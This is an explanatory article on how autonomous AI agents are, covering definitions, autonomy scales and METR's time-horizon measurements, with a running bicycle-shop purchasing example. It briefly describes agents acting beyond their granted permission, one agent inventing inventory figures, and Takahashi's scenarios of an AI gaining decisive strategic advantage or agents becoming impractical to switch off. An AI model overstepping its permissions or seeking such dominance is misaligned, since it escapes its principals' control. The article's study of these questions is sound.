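# The degree of autonomy of AI systems and the futures it leads to

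## What autonomy means for an AI system

An AI system is autonomous to the degree that it perceives, judges and acts without instruction from a person. A spelling checker that underlines a word and waits has very little autonomy, while a driverless taxi that crosses a city has much more. Since about 2023, developers have also been building large language models, the technology behind chatbots, into software that runs code, sends email and spends money over many steps, sometimes without a person watching.

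Koichi Takahashi, a researcher at the Japanese institute RIKEN, thinks that a good deal depends on how autonomous AI systems become. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023), the English version of a paper he presented in Japan in 2018, sorts the long-run outcomes into four scenarios. In the upper-bound scenario, AI runs into a fundamental limit and can never operate without human instruction. In the ecosystem scenario, many autonomous agents come to depend on one another, none of them dominates, and switching them off becomes as impractical as switching off the power grid. In the multipolar scenario, one agent could come to dominate, but treaties, politics or rivalry prevent it. In the singleton scenario, one AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, which Takahashi defines as having an effective answer to every possible move by its opponents.

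Autonomy separates the upper-bound scenario from the ecosystem scenario. If machines become able to perceive, judge and act in a continuing cycle without human instruction, Takahashi expects them to spread into nearly every part of society, because the economic reasons for using them are so strong. Without that ability, the ecosystem never forms. The definition of autonomy therefore matters a great deal, but people who study AI agents use the word in conflicting ways.

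### The cycle in a small company

Suppose a small company that sells and repairs bicycles uses an AI agent for its purchasing. The agent's work starts with perception. On Monday morning it reads in the stock system that the workshop, which uses about ten sets of brake pads a week, has 14 left, and in the supplier mail that the usual supplier has a three-week delay. The next step is judgement. The agent works out that the pads will run out before the delivery comes, compares two other suppliers, and decides to order 60 sets from the more expensive one, which can deliver by Thursday. The action is filling in the supplier's order form and committing the money. On Thursday the delivery is ten sets short, the agent finds this in the stock count, and the cycle starts again. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats this loop of gathering context, acting and observing the outcome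 as what separates an agent from a fixed workflow or a single prompt.

The company can hand over only part of the cycle. It could give the agent only the reading, so that the owner gets a summary of stock and mail every morning and does the rest herself. It could add the judgement and keep the action, so that the agent drafts an order and the owner places it. GrubMarket, which supplies software to food distributors, introduced something close to this in November 2026. Its agent prepares purchase orders from supplier documents, and staff can review each draft before they create an order, according to EconoTimes' *GrubMarket Adds AI Agent to Draft Food Distributors’ Purchase Orders* (2026). The company could also hand over the action alone, so that the owner decides on 60 sets from a particular supplier and the agent places the order. Or it could hand over everything within limits. *AWS Marketplace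 lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) describes such an arrangement at Amazon's cloud marketplace, where companies give agents a budget and rules for choosing software to buy.

AI models now run whole shops through something like the full cycle. In Project Vend, a 2025 experiment, Anthropic put one of its Claude models in charge of a small office shop, with a web search tool for finding products and an email tool for contacting wholesalers. Andon Labs, whose employees restocked that shop, has since opened a boutique in San Francisco. An agent named Luna handles inventory, pricing and dealings with vendors there, while human attendants fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

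Mistakes can occur at any stage of the cycle. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singaporean government agency, warns of a failure of perception in which one agent invents an inventory figure, which leads other agents to reorder far too much or too little. A Stockholm café run by Andon Labs provides an example of failed judgement. According to the company's account, quoted in Willison (2026), the café's AI manager, Mona, ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove, and then 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for its fresh sandwiches. A failure of action might be placing a sensible order twice.

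### Agents, principals and the loop

The word "agent" has no settled definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. Both definitions require a good deal of autonomy, which makes it awkward to ask how autonomous a given agent is. A wider definition avoids this problem by counting any AI system that takes actions in an environment as an agent. Such a system is usually a model combined with tools (the software through which it acts) and memory. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses the term in roughly this way.

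The principal is the person, organisation or other AI system on whose behalf the agent acts. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, point to the term's use in law and economics, where company directors act for shareholders and attorneys act for clients. Feng and colleagues instead use the term "user" for whoever issues the initial request. The user and the principal can be different. In the bicycle company, a mechanic who asks the agent for more inner tubes is its user, but its principal is the company, whose money it spends.

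A person is in the loop when she approves each action, on the loop when she watches and can intervene, and out of the loop when she does neither. If an AI agent orders stock for a bicycle shop, the owner might approve every order, watch the orders on a screen where she can cancel them, or learn of them later from the bank statement. Her role can also vary by order. IMDA's framework describes agents that need approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. With such a threshold, the owner could be in the loop for a €4,000 order of frames and out of it for a €30 order of tyre patches.

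### Capability, agency, permission and goals

Autonomy is distinct from capability, which is how well a system does a task. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they stress that this is a choice. An agent can do well on every benchmark and still have low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. A weak agent can run alone if the job is simple enough, and Mona had considerable autonomy as a café manager despite lacking basic knowledge about eggs.

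Capability and autonomy are still related. Takahashi ties autonomy to versatility, the ability to cope with exceptions and changing circumstances, and this seems right for purchasing. An agent that cannot understand a supplier's bankruptcy notice will have to stop and ask a person, or at least it should. But Takahashi conflates capability and autonomy at one important point. He describes the upper-bound scenario once as a limit that keeps AI's cognitive abilities below the human level, and once as a failure ever to operate without human instruction. Only the second description is about autonomy. He also allows for an ecosystem of agents below the human level, which would fit the scenario under the first description but refute it under the second.

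Feng and colleagues use "agency" to mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which increases when an agent has more tools. In their examples, an agent that can only call a calculator but runs continuously in the background of an application, doing large volumes of calculations unsupervised, has low agency and high autonomy. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback before continuing has higher agency and lower autonomy. Similarly, if the bicycle company gives its purchasing agent access to the bank account but the owner still signs every payment, the agent's agency increases while its autonomy stays the same.

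Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, accept this distinction but argue that designers should not set the two independently. An agent that runs alone gives people fewer chances to catch its errors, so it should have fewer ways to do damage. They are comfortable with an agent that continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard, with a human supervisor who only reads the output and watches for exceptions, because the agent cannot alter official records. At the other extreme, they describe an agent that carries out a whole procurement process and writes to authoritative records at every step, while a human monitors it but approves none of the steps. They regard this arrangement as the most valuable and the hardest to deploy. They also observe that whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who approved it. If the owner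 signs an order for the wrong frames, they are just as hard to send back.

Permission is what the principal lets an agent do without asking. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from ExxonMobil, compares it to employment, where someone may be able to do a job and still need approval for it. The paper describes two of the company's systems. One finds gaps in drilling sensor data, diagnoses the cause and starts repair jobs. It could do all this alone, but a human supervisor approves the consequential steps because a bad repair job can corrupt downstream data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could do more, but it only gives advice because a mistake in sizing equipment cannot be undone once the equipment is down the well.

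An agent's autonomy depends on what it does as well as what it is permitted to do. It may ask for approval it does not need, or it may act outside its authority, which IMDA lists as a separate risk.

The most demanding sense of autonomy concerns who sets a system's goals. In philosophy, autonomy means self-government, from the Greek for giving oneself the law. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled et al., 2025) applies this idea to machines, using a scale from Zeigler (1990). At the lowest level a system achieves the objectives it is given, at the next it adapts to changes in its environment, and at the highest it develops its own objectives. The paper calls a system fully autonomous only if it reaches the highest level and no responsible human oversees it.

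A purchasing agent told to keep a bicycle workshop supplied within a budget may invent subgoals, such as finding a second source of chains, but it will not decide that the company should sell scooters. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) borrows the terms self-sufficiency and self-directedness from older work by Bradshaw and colleagues. The purchasing agent could be highly self-sufficient, because it can do its job without help, but hardly self-directed, because its owner sets its goal. An economy full of such agents would already be very different from today's, so it makes little sense to reserve the word "autonomous" for machines that choose their own ends.

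*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) counts an agent as autonomous when nobody holds an operative mandate over it, regardless of where its goals came from or how it behaves. If an owner gives the agent goals and keeps the authority to revoke or override them, the agent is a delegate, however long it runs by itself. This definition describes a useful legal or organisational status. Under it, an agent that handled purchasing alone for ten years would not count as autonomous if the owner could still cancel the arrangement.

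### Four dimensions of an agent

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat several of these properties separately within a single description. They compare seven definitions of AI agents from computer science and derive four dimensions from them, rating each from 0 to 5.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. Efficacy is the ability to perceive an environment and have a causal effect on it. They rate it by combining how much the agent can change with where it acts, which may be a simulation, the real world through human intermediaries, or the physical world directly. A slight ability to change physical things directly gets the same rating as a moderate ability to change the world through people. Goal complexity is lowest when the agent directly pursues a single aim, and higher when it has goals that it must break into many subgoals and balance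 against each other. At the highest level, the agent generates its own goals, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, unlike Adewumi and colleagues, treat choosing goals as separate from autonomy. Generality is the breadth of tasks and domains in which the agent works well.

Their profiles of AlphaGo and Waymo make a good comparison. AlphaGo is the program Google DeepMind built to play the board game Go, and Waymo operates driverless cars.

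| Dimension | AlphaGo | Waymo car |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 3: plays without oversight, but people start and end games and manage technical problems | 4: drives without human control, but may request help in unusual cases |
| Efficacy | 1: affects only a simulated game | 4: acts in physical traffic, with little or no possibility of reversal |
| Goal complexity | 2: one aim, winning, through a complex sequence of moves | 4: balances safety, speed, comfort and traffic rules |
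| Generality | 1: Go only | 2: the bundle of tasks that make up driving |

The car and AlphaGo differ by only one step in autonomy but by three in efficacy. The car needs far closer oversight mainly because it moves among people, which the autonomy rating hardly reflects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also give AlphaGo the same autonomy rating as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with tools that can operate a computer across many kinds of work. A regulator can learn very little about what might go wrong from an autonomy score alone.

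Some of the ratings are debatable. Nobody instructs AlphaGo during a game, and it seems to lose marks because people start the games and handle tournament protocol, although a passenger starts a Waymo trip too. The score depends on what counts as part of the task, which is harder to decide for open-ended work such as purchasing than for Go. Profiles also change over time. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel emphasise that the same model can have very different profiles, depending on the tools developers give it and the setting in which they deploy it.

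### Three hard cases

Whether a thermostat is autonomous depends on the definition. It senses the temperature, compares it with a setting and switches the boiler on or off, for years, with nobody involved. Adewumi and colleagues mention it as the usual example of the most basic kind of agent, one that follows fixed condition-action rules. Feng and colleagues start from a definition in robotics, the ability to operate without a human operator for a protracted period, which a thermostat easily meets. IMDA's framework instead treats autonomy as the degree to which an agent decides when and how to act, so an agent that follows detailed instructions, as a thermostat does, has very little.

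Both answers are partly right. The thermostat's designers did its judging in advance, so the middle of the cycle involves almost no judgment. The bicycle company's stock software could have a similar rule that orders 60 sets of brake pads whenever the count falls below 15, and it would keep ordering from a supplier that had gone out of business. The best solution is probably to say that autonomy always covers some range of situations, and that a thermostat has complete autonomy over a tiny range. This is also a reason to be careful with Takahashi's remark that a machine's autonomy is the amount of time for which it can act without human directions, because by that measure a thermostat is more autonomous than any existing language model.

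Suppose the purchasing agent could do a month's ordering without a mistake, but its owner makes it ask before every step. Feng and colleagues would say it has low autonomy, because their definition depends on how the developers designed it to operate. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as a capacity, so by their definition it arguably has a lot, since it could still do the ordering without asking. The disagreement is only about what the word means, but it could mislead anyone comparing two published autonomy ratings.

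After 300 good orders, the owner may approve the next hundred without reading them. The agent is then purchasing by itself, even though she is formally still in the loop. IMDA's framework describes automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too readily, as a growing concern with capable agents, and calls on organisations to audit regularly whether their human oversight still works.

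Feng and colleagues allow an agent's user to be another AI, so some agents may never deal with a person. In their example, someone asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot consults a specialist medical agent, which makes the chatbot that agent's user. Andon Labs organises its shops in a similar way. Fortune (2026) described a lead agent that acts as chief executive, with sub-agents under it for procurement, customer communications and logistics. If such a procurement agent had to clear every order with the lead agent, its user would be involved at every step. Its autonomy would therefore be low under Feng and colleagues' definition, even though no human had seen any of the orders.

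For questions about human control, it is better to look at the whole system and ask where the nearest person is. Safin and Balta do this when they say that delegating to a sub-agent raises autonomy, since an AI takes over a step that a person used to handle. Takahashi's phrase "without human instruction" has the same effect. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* describes the extreme case, in which one agent builds another and keeps no authority over it. The new agent is autonomous from its first step, even if a person or company still owns it and is legally responsible for it.

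### Ability, permission and use

Distinguishing three quantities resolves much of the disagreement. Unaided ability is what a system can complete with no human help, whether or not it is allowed to. Granted autonomy is what the system may do without asking. Exercised autonomy is what it does in actual use without human involvement. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition is mostly about unaided ability. Zheng and colleagues' notion of permission is about granted autonomy, and Feng and colleagues' idea of autonomy as a design decision is more or less about the same thing.

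Suppose the bicycle company needs to place 100 orders in a month. In a trial on a copy of the company's records, the agent gets 90 of them right without help. The owner lets it place any order under €500 without asking, which covers 70 orders. It places 55 of those alone and brings the other 15 to her because it cannot determine a price or a part number. Its unaided ability is then 90 orders, its granted autonomy is 70, and its exercised autonomy is 55.

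The numbers don't always fall in that order. Andon Labs granted Mona more autonomy than Mona could handle, and an agent that oversteps its permission exercises more autonomy than it was granted. Still, the pattern in the example seems to be common. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions with the company's models and reported a "deployment overhang", meaning that the models can handle more autonomy than they exercise.

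The size of that overhang is hard to determine because tests and usage records measure different things. The ability estimates that Anthropic's researchers cite come from METR, an independent evaluation group that measures a task's difficulty by how long a human would need to do it. METR tests models in an idealised setting, with no human interaction and no real consequences. The usage records show how long a model worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user.

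Takahashi's fork depends on whether machines will become able to run the cycle without human help. If they do, he expects people to allow and use them, because autonomous machines would be so profitable. None of his four scenarios covers an AI that could do all of a company's purchasing but was never allowed to place an order.

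## Scales of autonomy

A purchasing agent that places 55 of 100 orders alone is more autonomous than a spreadsheet and less autonomous than a human buyer. Engineers have been rating autonomy with numbers since the 1970s, and at least a dozen scales now exist. The same system often gets different numbers on different scales, mainly because the scales measure different things.

### Ten levels for one decision

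The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Diving was dangerous and fully autonomous robots were out of reach, so engineers had to decide which parts of a job to give to the computer. In one example from MIT at the time, an operator could program an arm to take a nut off a bolt. The arm gripped the nut, turned it and pulled. If the resistance exceeded a set force, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm turned it again. The operator could take over at any point by pulling a control stick.

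Sheridan and Verplank ranked the possible divisions of labour from 1 to 10. Later writers usually follow the version in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), which runs roughly as follows.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the human decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
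| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no regard to the human |

The biggest change is between levels 5 and 6, where the agent no longer needs approval and acts unless the human objects. If the owner of the bicycle company never opens her messages, a level 5 agent buys nothing, while a level 6 agent buys everything it proposed. Up to level 5, the levels differ in how many options the computer offers, and from level 7 they differ in what the human finds out afterwards. A step from 3 to 4 is therefore hard to compare with a step from 8 to 9, although each adds one to the score.

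Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also saw that the ten levels mostly grade decisions, though machines do other things too. They proposed grading four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. This splits the judging step in the cycle of perceiving, judging and acting into two. An agent that only drafts orders for the owner is high on the first three functions and low on the fourth, while one that only places the orders she has chosen is low on the first three and high on the fourth. No single number could distinguish these two agents from each other and from one that does a moderate amount of everything.

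The four-function model came with advice that designers could heavily automate the gathering and analysis of information if the technology was reliable. They should be more cautious about automating decisions where errors have serious consequences, because people who stop making decisions tend to lose track of the situation. In an exchange, the human-factors researchers Jamieson, Skraaning and David Kaber agreed that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions can differ frustratingly from real-life observations. The model is more reliable as a way to describe how tasks are divided between people and machines.

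### Who takes over when a car fails

SAE J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International, is the scale the public is most likely to know. It gives driving automation six levels, from 0 to 5, and uses two ideas that most later scales omit. The first is the operational design domain, meaning the conditions a system's makers built it for, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. The second is the fallback, meaning who or what responds when the system fails or leaves its domain.

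At level 0 a human does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake briefly in an emergency. At level 1 the car either steers or controls its speed, and at level 2 it does both, but the driver still has to watch the road. At level 3 the car does all the driving within its domain, but a person must be ready to take over when alerted. At level 4 nobody needs to be ready, because the car can bring itself to a safe stop. Level 5 is the same as level 4 but without limits on the domain.

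The step from 2 to 3 moves the job of watching the road from the driver to the car, and the step from 3 to 4 moves the fallback as well. The step from 4 to 5 only widens the conditions in which the car can drive itself, and the standard has no intermediate grades for how wide they are. A shuttle that circles a campus at walking pace and a taxi that covers a whole city can both be at level 4, so the level means little unless the conditions are also stated.

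J3016 also assigns its levels to features, not to whole vehicles. A car might have a level 3 feature for motorway traffic jams and a level 2 feature for other roads, and the driver's duties depend on which is running. The standard discourages the word "autonomous", partly because people use it to mean many things.

### Scales for AI agents

In *Levels of AGI*, Morris and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind published an influential early scale for general AI systems. Its six levels of autonomy run from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as an agent. They linked these to a separate scale of performance, reasoning that better systems make higher levels of autonomy possible, though designers might still choose lower ones. They expected the final level to require a general system that performed at least as well as the top one percent of skilled adults. Andon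 Labs put Mona in charge of its café even though Mona fell far short of that standard, which suggests that the paper tied autonomy too closely to performance.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel modeled their scale on the one for vehicles. At A.0, a system can act only as its principal dictates. At A.1 it can do a single task by itself, and at A.2 a range of tasks, with the principal ready to take control at any time. At A.3 it does most tasks independently but needs input on critical questions. At A.4 it does every task in certain circumstances, and the principal keeps oversight for when those circumstances don't hold. At A.5 it does everything without oversight.

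This version mostly measures the range of tasks an agent does alone. The phrase "certain circumstances" partly preserves the operational domain, but the fallback is weaker, since an A.4 agent can rely on its principal when things go wrong, while a level 4 car cannot rely on its passenger. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider A.5, the top of the scale, undesirable unless the system is robustly aligned, has very limited capabilities and can affect only a contained environment.

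Feng and colleagues built their scale around the user instead. They define five levels by the role that is left for her.

| Level | User's role | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plan the work, make the decisions, call on the agent for help, and accept or refuse anything it suggests |
| 2 | Collaborator | Edit the plan, keep some tasks for herself, and change or take over the agent's work at any time |
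| 3 | Consultant | Answer questions, comment, pause the agent and request changes, though she may have no way to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Choose in advance which actions need approval, accept or reject them, and supply missing items such as passwords |
| 5 | Observer | Read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch |

The running example keeps the model, tools and request the same at every level. A user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022. When the level 2 agent finds an article behind a paywall, it tells the user, who decides whether to get it or skip it. The level 4 agent asks for passwords to databases with login pages and otherwise ignores what it cannot open. The level 5 agent keeps trying to solve such problems or changes its approach to avoid them, without asking anyone. For the final report, a level 3 agent may ask what the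 user wants, while a level 4 agent picks a casual document with bullet points and asks the user to confirm. These agents are equally capable, which supports the claim that the level of autonomy is a design choice.

The vocabulary can be confusing. Morris and colleagues call the AI a consultant at a fairly low level of autonomy, while Feng and colleagues call the user a consultant at a middling one. The name of OpenAI's product Operator, which Feng and colleagues place at level 2, adds to the confusion.

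A more serious difficulty is that the five roles combine how often the agent consults its user with what controls she has. These change together in the example, but they don't have to. Suppose an agent works for a week without asking its user anything, but she can inspect the work and take over whenever she likes. Her lack of involvement suggests level 4 or 5, while her controls suggest level 2.

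### One purchasing agent, four scores

As before, the bicycle company's agent needs approval only for orders of €500 or more, and it brings the owner any order it can't complete. Suppose it also sends her a list of its purchases every evening. J3016 applies only to vehicles, so the agent's score on it is an analogy.

| Scale | What it mainly counts | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten levels | Who makes a decision and who hears of it | 7 under €500, 5 above | It buys small items and reports them, but needs approval for large ones |
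| SAE J3016 | Who takes over on failure | 3 of 5 | The owner has to deal with orders it cannot complete |
| A.0 to A.5 | Range of tasks done alone | 3 of 5 | It places most orders alone but needs input on the important ones |
| Five user roles | What remains for the user | 4 of 5 | The owner only approves large orders and clears up problems |

The two scores of 3 agree by accident. Small changes to the arrangement show that each scale responds to something different.

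If the owner stops the evening list and checks purchases only when she thinks of it, the agent goes from level 7 to level 8 on the ten-level scale, and its other scores don't change. If she gives it a rule for failed orders, such as buying a week's supply from the usual supplier, it no longer needs her as a fallback and could reach level 4 on the vehicle scale. She remains an approver because large orders still come to her.

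Suppose instead that she lets the agent buy only brake pads and buys everything else herself. The agent falls to A.1 because it now does only one task, but it can still buy the pads exactly as it did before. Finally, if she installed software that let her open, edit and take over any unfinished order, she would look more like a collaborator, at level 2, even if she never used the software.

The vehicle analogy is weakest when the system has to stop safely. A car in trouble can pull over within seconds. A purchasing agent that stops buying does no harm at first, but the workshop's 14 sets of brake pads will last only about a week and a half. The owner has days to respond, while a level 3 driver may have seconds, so one could argue that the agent already qualifies as level 4. Applying the vehicle levels to office work requires deciding what counts as failure and how soon someone must react.

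### A field with several scales

A scale restricted to one field should be more exact. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) proposes six levels for machines that do science. A level 0 system performs only the calculations or searches that a person requests, and a level 1 system does one bounded task, such as analysing a dataset. A level 2 system combines several tasks, but humans intervene repeatedly. At level 3, humans fix the question and the set of possible experiments, and the system chooses which experiments to do, runs them and updates its model. At level 4, the system conducts a research programme, including its own subsidiary questions, while humans set the broad goals, resources, ethical limits and review points. At level 5, the system decides which scientific problems are important and invents concepts and methods to solve them.

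King wants the field to have one framework and wants researchers to report autonomy separately from capability, generality, scale, reliability, scientific significance and risk. A level 5 system could produce nonsense while a level 3 system makes an important discovery. King's proposal is sensible, but the field has no common framework. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) has levels from 0 to 4 and reserves level 3 for systems whose results are credible without humans routinely checking each step. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper about an open model for mathematics and search, has levels from 1 to 5, and its level 3 requires human approval for consequential decisions. A research group told that a system is at level 3 might therefore not know whether the group still has to approve any decisions.

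A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic materials, can have different levels of autonomy on different scales. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) cites it as an example of level 5, full autonomy, because it runs the scientific loop without human supervision. King describes it as a self-driving laboratory confined to its materials domain, which fits King's level 3. Both could be correct, since the first scale is based on whether a human is present during the loop and King's is based on who chose the problem.

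*Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* also rejects level 5, the highest level, as an unacceptable operational risk at large national facilities. Many research groups share these facilities, every user needs something different, and a failure at an experimental station is expensive. The paper aims for levels 3 and 4 instead.

### The case against ladders

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, a group of advisers to the US military, told the Pentagon in its briefing slides to "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy" and to work out which cognitive functions to delegate to the human and which to the computer. The board's report, *The Role of Autonomy in Department of Defense (DoD) Systems* (2012), nevertheless called for the military to use autonomy more aggressively, according to FAS's *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*.

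*DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) quotes the Board's definition of autonomy as a capability that makes "a particular action of a system" automatic or, within set boundaries, self-governing. If autonomy belongs to particular actions, a whole aircraft has no single level of autonomy. It might hold its altitude on its own, propose a route for approval, and leave the choice of targets entirely to a person, all in the same minute.

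The Board proposed looking at a system in terms of cognitive echelon, mission timelines and trade-offs between human and machine (ClearanceJobs, 2012). An echelon is roughly a person's place in the chain of responsibility. In the bicycle company, the mechanic, the owner and the accountant would each want different things from the purchasing agent. Timelines matter because the owner may want to approve everything during a cash shortage in January and almost nothing during the spring rush. One trade-off is that fewer approvals save the owner time but may leave her with more unsuitable frames.

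*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw and colleagues, 2013) rejects two ideas behind the ladder, that autonomy has only one dimension and that levels are a sound scientific basis for planning new systems. Handing a function to a machine also changes the work that people do, so autonomy can't be measured just by counting the jobs that have moved from people to machines. When the agent takes over small orders, for example, the owner has to check a list every evening, a new job that isn't included in any level of the ladder.

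Evidence from AI research suggests that the autonomy agents can be given varies by function. Nine contributors to *ZGCM-1* rated how much responsibility agents could take in 11 kinds of AI development work, assigning levels from 2 to 4. They saw much more room for autonomy in operational tasks than in design. These are one team's opinions about its own work, so the exact levels deserve little weight, but the variation between tasks is plausible. *ZGCM-1* concludes that giving each task its own level describes the workflow better than a single level for the whole.

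Giving a system a single autonomy score requires a rule for combining its levels on different tasks. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, gives each system the highest level it reaches. Under that rule, a system that ran experiments independently but needed constant help with its analysis would get the same score as one that needed help with neither. An average is no better, because an agent at level 1 for half its tasks and level 5 for the other half would score 3, although it performs no task at that level.

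The survey also marks levels that developers claim for their own systems without an external check. This is useful because developers have an interest in a high level when they are selling a system and a low one when regulators are examining it.

Defenders of ladders can concede nearly all of this. A regulator who has to write one rule for thousands of products cannot study the echelons and timelines of each, and a small company choosing purchasing software won't. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that without gradations, regulators may apply identical standards to very different agents, and so burden harmless ones or miss dangerous ones. They suggest periodic review for an agent at A.1, and continuous monitoring with a means of override at A.4. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), which uses three rungs called tool, analyst and scientist, argues more modestly that placing a system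 on a particular rung is at least better than just calling it autonomous.

### What a single number can bear

The vehicle levels have lasted because they cover one activity and define what one person must do. A driver who knows she is using a level 2 feature knows she has to watch the road. Feng and colleagues' roles could do the same for software. A buyer who sees "approver" on a purchasing product would know that it will interrupt her for certain decisions and that she should not expect to edit its work as it runs.

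A number can also serve as a clear ceiling, such as "no higher than level 4 on any task", and for this purpose the highest level is the right one to report. Feng and colleagues' proposed autonomy certificates would use levels this way. A number is also reasonable for tracking one product across versions, provided the task and the scale stay the same.

An agent's level of autonomy is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. Feng and colleagues imagine a safety framework that treats an agent as riskier once it can earn money entirely by itself. An agent that needs a user's approval would count as less risky, but if it can earn the same money after a single click, the two are about equally risky. Requiring approval is a safeguard only if the user would sometimes refuse.

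Scales of autonomy are bad at measuring progress. They rank levels without defining the distances between them, so they can't show whether going from level 3 to 4 is harder than going from 4 to 5, or how many years either step should take. A forecast that AI will "reach level 5" by some date is close to meaningless unless it specifies the scale and the task.

In Takahashi's fork, "without human instruction" need not mean level 5, the highest level of autonomy. The ecosystem scenario could arise sooner, from agents that each work in a limited domain and occasionally need a person, as the driverless taxis of 2026 do. Whether it does depends on how wide those domains are, how much of the economy they cover together, and how long an agent can go before it needs a person, none of which an autonomy level specifies.

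## How long a task AI can finish unaided

Two agents at the same level of autonomy can differ greatly in how much work they do before they need a person. The best-known closely related measure is the time horizon, which the evaluation group METR introduced in March 2025. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert would take. METR gives the AI a task, leaves it alone until it finishes, and checks the result, so the horizon measures what the AI can do unaided.

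### Timing people, then testing the AI

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced the main test suite of 2026, which has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks take a person a few minutes or less, and 31 take eight hours or more. Every task is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check.

METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of a task is usually the geometric mean of how long the successful attempts took. If one engineer takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

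The AI then gets the same instructions and attempts each task six times. It usually succeeds at short tasks and fails at long ones, with mixed results in between. METR summarises these results by fitting a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the AI's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which borrows the method for mathematics problems, writes the curve in essentially this form:

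P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

P is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is one half, so METR can read the horizon off the curve where it crosses 50%.

Suppose an AI has a horizon of 12 hours and β is 0.6, a value chosen for illustration. A 3-hour task is two doublings shorter than 12 hours, so the AI's chance of success is 1/(1 + exp(−1.2)), or about 77%. On a 48-hour task, which is two doublings longer, the chance is about 23%. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives about 2.3 doublings, so the 80% horizon is 12 hours halved 2.3 times, or about 2.4 hours.

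The same AI could therefore have a horizon of 12 hours or 2.4 hours, depending on how much reliability its user wants. Extending the formula to 99% reliability gives a horizon of less than four minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to estimate them, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

An AI that completes half of all tasks of a given length can still be consistently good at some of them and consistently bad at others. METR found that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An owner who learned which tasks her agent always gets right could let it do those unsupervised, even if it failed half of all tasks of that length.

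### From minutes to a working week

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., METR, March 2025) found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown roughly 3.3-fold each year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model in the paper, had a horizon of about an hour.

METR released Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, enlarging the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubling the number that take eight hours or longer. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at about seven months, but the estimate since 2023 fell from 165 days on the old tasks to 131 on the new ones. For models since 2024, it was 89 days. Changing the tasks also raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%.

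| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
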